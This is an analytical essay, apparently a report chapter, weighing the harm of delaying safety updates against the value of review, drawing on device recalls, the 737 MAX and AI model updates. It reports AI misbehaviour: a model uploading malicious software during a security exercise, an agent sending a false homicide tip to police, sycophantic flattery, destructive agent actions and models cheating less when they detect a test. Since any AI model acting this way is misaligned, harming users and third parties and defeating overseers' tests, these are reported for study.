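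Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded makers had 5.9 times the odds of private ones, which the researchers think might reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. The difference could also arise because large companies sell more units and so receive more fault reports. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

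A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests a weaker link between missing validation and recalls. Of the 903 devices it followed, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The raw figures resemble the earlier result, with recalls for 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But much of the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the modelled chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

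Ren and colleagues also found that devices whose public records did not reveal whether a study existed were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. They count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the rate is higher. Testing a device on patients before release is sensible for other reasons, but these two studies do not establish how many recalls it would prevent.

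The clearest difference was that 2.1% of devices sold as software alone had recalls, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Many recalls of "AI-enabled" devices may therefore have little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls over low battery life, a cracking probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

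### Software faults, and repairs delivered by hand

Software causes a large share of recalls among AI-enabled devices, though the figure depends on who classifies the fault. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75.2%) to software problems, including wrong doses and scans sent to the wrong patient's file. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) relies on the official root causes, which come mainly from the makers, and attributes 75 of 162 recalls (46%) to software, compared with 9% for other cleared devices. The makers were still investigating another 37 recalls, so the true share is probably higher than 46%.

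An update can usually repair faulty software, but for years most updates to medical devices had to be delivered physically. Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, studied 523 recalls for software faults between 2002 and 2010. Recall notices mentioned an upgrade in 428 cases (81.8%), but only 13 (2.5%) offered one online. For most class I recalls, a company representative had to visit the site or the customer had to send the device back. Patients could therefore remain exposed to a fault after engineers had fixed it and any review was over. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers mostly avoids this delivery delay, so the review makes up a larger share of the wait.

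Repairs can also introduce faults. Chen and colleagues traced seven of the 162 AI recalls to software changes or the way companies managed them. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 fully approved devices through 10,776 later FDA-approved changes. Each additional change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. In one case, the FDA approved a new design for part of a heart pump in 2010, and a class I recall involving that part followed in 2012.

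The 28% does not mean that each change adds that much danger. Heavily used devices may have both more changes and more recalls, as the researchers acknowledge. A maker may also request several changes because it has discovered a fault. But the finding is still a good reason to check repairs for regressions, especially since most of the changes needed no new clinical data.

### What a recall count leaves out

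The number of recalls gives almost no idea of how many people were harmed, because a recall is a correction rather than an injury. In Lin and colleagues' study of 691 devices, 40 were recalled a total of 113 times, including one that was recalled 27 times. The FDA received 489 adverse event reports across all 691 devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, though some injuries surely went unreported.

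The recall class is not a reliable measure of total harm either. Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared a metal hip implant with a class II recall to a surgical stapler with a class I recall, and judged that the implant did far more damage to public health. The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant, withdrew it without a formal recall.

A careful company may have more recalls than a careless one because it looks harder for faults. Heavily used devices also produce more reports, and recall databases do not record how often people use each device, so researchers cannot calculate a harm rate. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events (59.3%) were still open, or "unresolved", when their study ended. But the FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied with the company's efforts, which may be long after most customers have the repair.

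Recall counts leave out the defects that reviewers caught, which is the most important omission for judging a review. In the earlier formula, recalls reflect the flaws that the review missed, p × (1 − q), while the benefit of the review depends on the flaws it found, p × q. A high recall rate could mean that reviewers are poor at finding flaws, or that they found many and there were many more to find.

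### Guidant's old stock

The Ventak Prizm 2 DR was an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2002 its maker, Guidant, learned that some units could short-circuit when the patient needed a shock. Guidant changed the design that year but kept selling units it had already built, and it did not warn doctors for three years.

In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart disease, died on a cycling trip in Utah after his defibrillator short-circuited. His doctors urged the manufacturer, Guidant, to warn other patients. The New York Times published the story that May, when about 24,000 people had the device and the company knew of roughly 25 other failures. Guidant announced a recall in June, and the FDA designated it class I, the most serious category.

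Guidant argued that failures were rare and that a warning might lead patients to have replacement surgery, which carries its own risk of infection. At roughly one known failure per thousand devices, surgery could well have been the greater danger for some people who already had the implant. But this does not justify selling the old stock, because swapping a boxed unit for a repaired one requires no surgery. Oukrop received his defibrillator in 2001, so the later sales did not harm him. An early warning could have given him and his doctors the choice of replacing it.

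Guidant caused almost all of this delay. The repaired version was not waiting for the FDA. According to the US Justice Department, Guidant told the agency in 2003 that the change did not affect safety. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty to misleading the FDA about the change and to failing to promptly report a correction to another model. The FDA had a smaller part in the later silence. The New York Times reported that the agency had received data on the short circuits months before the recall but had not made the data public.

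### The unfinished repair of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing began working on a fix that would compare two sensors and limit how far the software could move the plane. Other 737 MAXs kept flying meanwhile, and on 10 March 2019 the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people.

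As a stopgap, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, had ordered airlines in November 2018 to give pilots instructions for countering the software. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric controls that the software used, but could not regain control of the plane. A stopgap that depends on people reacting correctly within seconds may protect far fewer people than it seems to.

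The FAA had also estimated the danger of leaving the software alone. In an internal analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee published a year later, it predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a repair, or one every two or three years. The estimate assumed thousands of aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service, so the immediate risk was lower. Officials accepted the risk of delay harm and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the repair.

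The two crashes were 132 days apart. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that Boeing submitted its proposed repair for certification on 21 January 2019. Boeing spent the first 84 days developing the repair, and the last 48 went to official testing and further work by the company. Boeing and the FAA were already discussing the repair before January, so these dates don't clearly show how much of the delay each was responsible for. The Wall Street Journal reported that the two had expected to finish in early January but disagreed over technical questions and how extensive the changes should be.

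The same newspaper cited American officials who said that the government shutdown, from 22 December to 25 January, had stopped work on the repair for five weeks. The FAA denied that the shutdown had caused a delay. Even if the officials were right, the repair probably would not have been ready before the second crash without the shutdown. Boeing announced on 16 May that it had finished the software, and five weeks earlier would have been 11 April, a month after the crash. This estimate is rough, because the crash may have led Boeing to do more work than it had planned.

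Boeing was more clearly responsible for another delay. In 2017 it found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The company decided this did not affect safety, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA took 20 months to let it fly again. In June 2019, FAA pilots using a simulator found another fault, which could have slowed a crew's recovery from a dive. The version Boeing submitted in January would probably have contained this fault, so the longer review was valuable. The review also exposed no passengers to the old software, because the unrepaired planes were grounded. Between the crashes, the planes were still flying, so each extra day of work on the repair meant another day of flights without it.

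## AI updates that fixed safety flaws, and what waiting would have cost

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model that responded much better to people in distress. The update closely resembles the hypothetical chatbot fix in the earlier examples, and OpenAI published enough figures to roughly estimate how much harm a month's delay would have caused. The highest plausible estimate is about 100 times the lowest, because OpenAI did not publish how often the old version responded badly.

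### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI had released the predecessor, a version of GPT-5 Instant, on 15 August. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers. OpenAI wanted the new version to recognise distress, calm the conversation, avoid agreeing with delusions and direct people to professional help.

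The company estimates that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common both in real conversations involving psychosis or mania and in those involving suicide or self-harm. It estimates a drop of about 80% in such answers where conversations involved emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other people.

OpenAI also ran automated tests on both versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable answers:

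| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm (intent) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm (instructions) | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The first two rows probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was likely to score poorly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Failures involving delusions, psychosis and mania fell by 90% on the test, but by an estimated 65% in real conversations. A reviewer who relied on the test alone would overestimate the harm of waiting.

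Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new version and earlier models. They judged that the new version gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on psychosis and similar emergencies, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. Any two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% if each had chosen by coin toss. The ratings are good evidence that the model had improved, but they don't measure the harm a delay would have caused, because GPT-4o was not the version that the update replaced.

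The update had a few small regressions. Besides scoring slightly lower on extremism, it invented answers to 52% of a set of about 4,000 factual questions, up from 49%. These questions must be much harder than everyday ones, since both versions got about half of them wrong. Far more people ask ChatGPT for facts than write to it in a crisis, so a reviewer might have wanted to know whether invented answers also became more common on ordinary questions. But nothing in the published results looks serious enough to justify keeping the old version for another month.

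### Thirty more days of the old version

OpenAI (2025) reported in July that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. In October it estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At July's volume, that is about 1.25 million such messages a day, or 37.5 million in 30 days.

The next step requires knowing what share of those messages the old version answered badly. OpenAI published the 65% fall but not the starting rate. The old version failed about 23% of a large set of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, so its rate in ordinary use was probably lower. That still leaves a wide range, so this table shows the result for three assumed rates.

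| Assumed share of poor answers from the old version | Poor answers in 30 days | Poor answers the update would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37,500 | 24,000 |
| 1% | 375,000 | 244,000 |
| 10% | 3.75 million | 2.4 million |

Some of the prevented answers should not count against a review, whichever row is right. OpenAI's 65% figure for suicide and self-harm covers the new model together with other safeguards introduced around the same time. The company had widened access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and it could have kept doing both while a reviewer examined the new version. If the new model alone accounted for a 40% fall, the figure in the middle row drops from 244,000 to 150,000.

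The message counts are uncertain too. The daily total dates from July and includes messages to every model in ChatGPT, not just the default one. Suicidal messages are so rare that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find most of them. If half of the 37.5 million were false alarms, every figure in the table would halve, although counting the messages OpenAI missed would raise them.

The same calculation applies to the other two problems. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. With a starting rate of 1%, a 30-day wait would have meant about 49,000 more poor answers on psychosis or mania and 180,000 more on emotional attachment. Adding these to the 244,000 would count some answers twice, since one message can show signs of several problems.

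### How many poor answers lead to an injury

In these figures, a poor answer is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines. It might encourage someone to attempt suicide, or be kind and sensible but leave out a helpline. Most people who receive a poor answer are probably not harmed by it, and some are harmed even after receiving a good one.

The number of poor answers is also not the number of people who received them. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so about a million people had such conversations each week, and many of them must have sent several messages.

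Nobody has measured how often a poor answer leads to a serious injury that a good answer would have prevented, so this example uses an invented rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, the 30-day wait would have seriously harmed about 2, 24 or 240 people, depending on the starting rate of poor answers. If the review had a 1% chance of catching a hidden flaw, then by the earlier formula, catching it would have to prevent serious harm to about 240, 2,400 or 24,000 people to make up for the wait.

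A randomized staged release could provide the missing number. The company would give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users and leave the rest on the old one for a few weeks. Researchers would then compare hospital admissions for self-harm in the two groups, with permission to link chat accounts to medical records. Half the users would stay on a flawed version during that time, but any staged release leaves some users on the old version, and a full review leaves everyone on it.

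The main obstacle is the number of people the trial would need. Suppose one distressed user in 1,000 goes to hospital for self-harm within a month on the old version, and the new version cuts that by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 1.5 million distressed users in each group. ChatGPT has about a million a week, many of them the same people from one week to the next, and only some would agree to share their medical records. The trial could easily take longer than the review it was supposed to inform. A smaller trial could ask people a week later whether they had contacted a friend or a helpline, which is more common than a hospital visit but a weaker measure of injuries.

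### Newer models that misbehave less

By 2026, developers were also comparing how their models behave as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the reported improvements are large:

| Older model | Newer model | Behaviour tested | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond an authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | About 80% | About 30% |
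| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Destructive action during programming work | 40–48% | 18–25% |

OpenAI based the first test on the July break-in at Hugging Face and ran it without the safeguards that protect the released product. The fall to zero is impressive, but engineers had good reason to train Astra not to repeat that incident, so a broader comparison is probably a better guide to everyday work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. People who used Sol while Astra was held back may therefore have suffered some delay harm. We can't estimate the number of incidents without Sol's rate, and the equivalent figure is also missing for the October update.

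The second comparison followed a real incident. During a security exercise, evaluators told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later tested several models in a simulation of the incident, and Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about as often as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

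Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Another month of the old tests would almost certainly not have exposed the flaw, so holding back Mythos 5.1 to run more tests of the same kind would have been a mistake. Anthropic has since added a test that imitates the incident.

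The third comparison comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. The evaluators wrote the beginning of each model's response and watched how the model continued it. Mythos Preview was less destructive than the other model but better at hacking, which makes it an example of the harder case. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in a security programme.

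Newer models are not always better behaved. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more than GPT-5.5 did, so by that measure the government's request to delay GPT-5.6 may have prevented some harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on most safety tests, but without the product's extra safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 overall. People who switched to Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5 probably got a safer model, but those who switched from Opus 5 may not have, so a reviewer calculating the harm of a delay has to know which model people would be leaving.

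Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models, and models may behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside tester, gave two versions of Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%, or about 40% less often. When the tester added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 7%, or 87% less often. The tester calls the work very tentative. If the pattern holds, reviewers whose tests are easy to recognise will overestimate how much harm releasing the new version would prevent.

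### Repairs that took days

Some flaws can be fixed without a new model. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model had regressed on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that changing its standing instructions largely fixed the problem. Engineers can write and test new instructions much faster than they can retrain a model, so they can also use this method as a stopgap during a review.

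A review can itself lead to a fast repair. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI switched off the separate programs that block such requests. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the model then refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio received access.

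The flaw was in a backup layer, since the variants with full safeguards had refused the requests. It was still worth fixing, because someone may find a way around the blocking programs. The timing suggests that a well-prepared outside reviewer can find an important problem in days. The review may not have added all 22 days to the wait.

### Why old versions stay in use without a review

Some businesses tie their software to one model version, and AI developers also keep old versions in some of their own products. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it said that its Codex and Work products would keep using the July versions. If a July version does harm there that the August version would have avoided, the harm results from OpenAI's choice of model for each product, not from a review.

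OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people complained that the new model felt cold. Particle News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged mistakes in the launch and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In the clinicians' comparison that October, the updated GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Customers who stayed with GPT-4o gave up some of that protection, although OpenAI sent some of their sensitive conversations to safer models.

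They may have had good reasons for their choice. Altman conceded on 14 October that ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no such problems, HODL FM reports. Older models are also not always more dangerous. Hugging Face researchers found that GPT-5 referred people to human help less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, according to Particle News.

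The estimate for the October update must exclude messages sent to older models that people had chosen to keep, because the update would not have reached them. If a fifth of the suicidal messages went to those models, then with a starting rate of 1%, the number of poor answers attributable to a 30-day review would fall from 244,000 to 195,000. A faster review would not have prevented the other 49,000, but they are a reason to consider retiring old models sooner or repairing them.

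Developers also use their older models for their own work. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

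The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. In the meantime, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which took effect much faster than retraining could.

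The false tip does not count as a harm of delay, because Anthropic already had newer models on sale in July and no reviewer was requiring it to use Haiku 4.5. A newer model might not have submitted the form, but Haiku 4.5 might not have either with better instructions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms altogether.

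## How an update presented as safer can turn out worse

The case against delay depends on the new version being safer than the old one. If it is more harmful, each day of review prevents harm, even if the reviewer finds nothing. Developers usually have test results that favour the update, but they may not have tested the behaviour that goes wrong. The update may also behave better while giving criminals a more capable tool.

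### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company intended it as a general improvement rather than a safety fix, and it passed the usual checks. But the update made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's engineers had combined several changes to ChatGPT, including better use of people's feedback and of what ChatGPT remembered about them. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score that guides training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so using the ratings probably rewarded agreement. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but according to OpenAI, together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

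The update generally did well on automated tests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

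Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's published rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic.

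OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, so the update was in use for roughly five days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

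As with Claude Mythos 5, another month of the same tests would probably not have exposed the flaw. A single test for sycophancy might have, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming. Users noticed the April version's flattery within days because it was absurd, while the milder March version stayed in service much longer. A fast rollback is therefore poor protection against a flaw that is hard to notice.

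The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not sort the cases by version, so we cannot use the cases to compare the April update with its predecessor.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and publish known limitations with each update. The promise to act on testers' judgment is probably the most useful, because testers may notice unexpected flaws that a sycophancy test would miss.

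### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and presented the new model as an advance in safety. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a comparison suggesting that GPT-5 was less safe. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse.

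| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 52 (43%) | 63 (53%) |
| Encouraged the user to continue | 9% | 99% |

The difference in harmful answers could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points fewer harmful answers for GPT-5 to 22 points more. CCDH would have needed roughly 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might give a clearer answer.

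The difference in encouragement is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. An offer that continues the conversation can be dangerous, such as offering to describe more ways to hide an eating disorder, or harmless, such as offering to help find a counsellor.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports mixed results for the fast model that replaced GPT-4o. The new model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. The clinicians' ratings that favoured GPT-5 came later and were of the version updated in October.

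Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

These results are compatible because the researchers tested different things. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that OpenAI told the Guardian that CCDH's study did not reflect the October update. OpenAI also said that CCDH had used GPT-5 through the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. That makes the study less informative about ChatGPT, but not about apps that other companies build on the model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) has since tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the consumer products and the developer interfaces to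 measure how much safety the consumer products add.

Whether an update is judged safer also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", which means answering as helpfully as it safely can rather than simply refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, who might be planning a display or building a bomb. CCDH considers safe completion less effective than refusal at preventing unsafe answers, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). In CCDH's tests, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write.

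A model can give harmful answers more often and still do less harm if those answers are milder on average. Suppose, using invented severities, that GPT-4o's 52 harmful answers averaged 3 points and GPT-5's 63 averaged 2. GPT-5's total would be lower, at 126 points compared with 156. OpenAI did find that the failures of GPT-5's slower reasoning model were less severe than those of its predecessor, o3, but that does not show the same is true of the models CCDH compared.

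GPT-5 may have been better for a person showing signs of psychosis and worse for someone who asked directly for something dangerous. A reviewer would need to know how common and how harmful each kind of conversation is before deciding which model should stay in use.

A test of only one version cannot show whether an update made the product safer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a newer test, apparently by the same group, in which 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful. Simple tricks to get around the safeguards raised this to 82%. Those results are strong reasons to repair the product, but judging the latest update would require running the same test on an earlier version.

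### Better behaviour, more hacking ability

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how an update can make a model better in one respect and more dangerous in another. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for its predecessor, Kimi K3, to 8.3%. But the model also became much better at hacking, even though Moonshot had tried to limit that ability.

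Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the rise to security-related material in the training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, providing the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts.

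| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model still solves 2.4 times as many tasks as K3. Moonshot can accurately say that it reduced the model's hacking ability, but only compared with a version it never released. A reviewer deciding whether to delay the update should compare it with K3, and the update would then fail the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test, no matter how much more truthful it had become.

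Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro by arguing that it still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and so doesn't extend what AI can do for an attacker. It also says the model helps people who defend old software. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored higher, at 85.7%.

The comparison with other models is relevant because the harm from a release includes only what attackers could not already do. But a company that runs a closed model can block suspicious requests and ban accounts, while Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro for download and cannot recall the copies. If every developer stays just behind the strongest available model, each release adds little danger, but the models that anyone can download keep getting more capable.

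Maier also notes that outsiders cannot check the internal test. Government institutes had tested K3's hacking skills, and similar tests of K3.1 Pro could show whether Moonshot's comparison holds. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute had estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

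### How many conversations a comparison needs

Even an honest comparison may be too small to measure the harms that matter most. If testers try a version n times and see no serious harm, they can be 95% confident only that its harm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be about 3,000 per million. This result would not show that the new version is safer than the hypothetical predecessor in the earlier example, which causes 2 serious harms per million uses.

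To compare two versions that both cause rare harms, researchers can estimate the number of uses they need of each one:

uses of each version = 7.85 × (h0 + h1) ÷ (h0 − h1)²

As before, h0 is the predecessor's harm rate and h1 is the new version's. Using 7.85 in the formula gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If the new version cuts the rate from 2 to 1 per million uses, they need about 24 million uses of each version. They would expect about 47 serious harms from the predecessor and 24 from the new version.

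| Predecessor's harm rate | Uses of each version to detect a halving | Uses of each version to detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 149,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 15 million |
| 2 in 1 million | 24 million | 750 million |

No reviewer can run 24 million realistic conversations by hand before release, but a popular chatbot has that many in hours. With 100 million uses a day split evenly between the versions, the company would have enough conversations in half a day. If 1% of uses went to the update, it would need only about 13 days, because the other 99% would measure the predecessor's rate very precisely.

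That assumes somebody can recognise every serious harm. Suppose instead that an automated detector catches them all but also raises 100 false alarms per million uses. The company would see 102 alarms per million uses from the predecessor and 101 from the update. It would need about 1.6 billion uses of each version to detect that difference from the alarms alone. If people checked the alarms, 24 million uses of each version would again be enough, but they would have to read about 2,400 flagged conversations per version.

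Developers avoid much of this difficulty by testing on prompts that are likely to go wrong. On OpenAI's set of hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 update cut failures from 23% to 9%. A test with about 130 conversations per version would usually detect a drop that large.

A test on hard prompts can exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, as it did for psychosis and mania in that update, but sometimes the two results are close. OpenAI's test score for sycophancy fell by 64% between GPT-4o and the fast GPT-5 model, and in an early trial with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free accounts and 75% for paid ones. Poor answers are much more common than the injuries they cause, so a reviewer can sample real conversations to check how well the test results match ordinary use.

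### When a model recognises a test

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently during the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding what it had done. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, so some of the reduction may disappear in ordinary use.

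In peralice's tests of Claude Fable, the newer version cheated about 40% less than its predecessor, but 87% less when a line announced a benchmark. A gap that size could distort a decision about how long to review an update. If the same percentages applied to a predecessor that seriously harms 200 people a day, the reviewer would estimate the harm of delay at 174 people a day when the true figure was 80, and would cut the review to less than half the length it needed.

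If both versions recognise a test and change their behaviour equally, the comparison may still be fair. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by giving both versions messages from real past conversations, with names and other private details removed. This works well for a single answer but less well for a long conversation, because the person's later messages were replies to the old version and might have been different with the new one.

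### Evidence a reviewer could use

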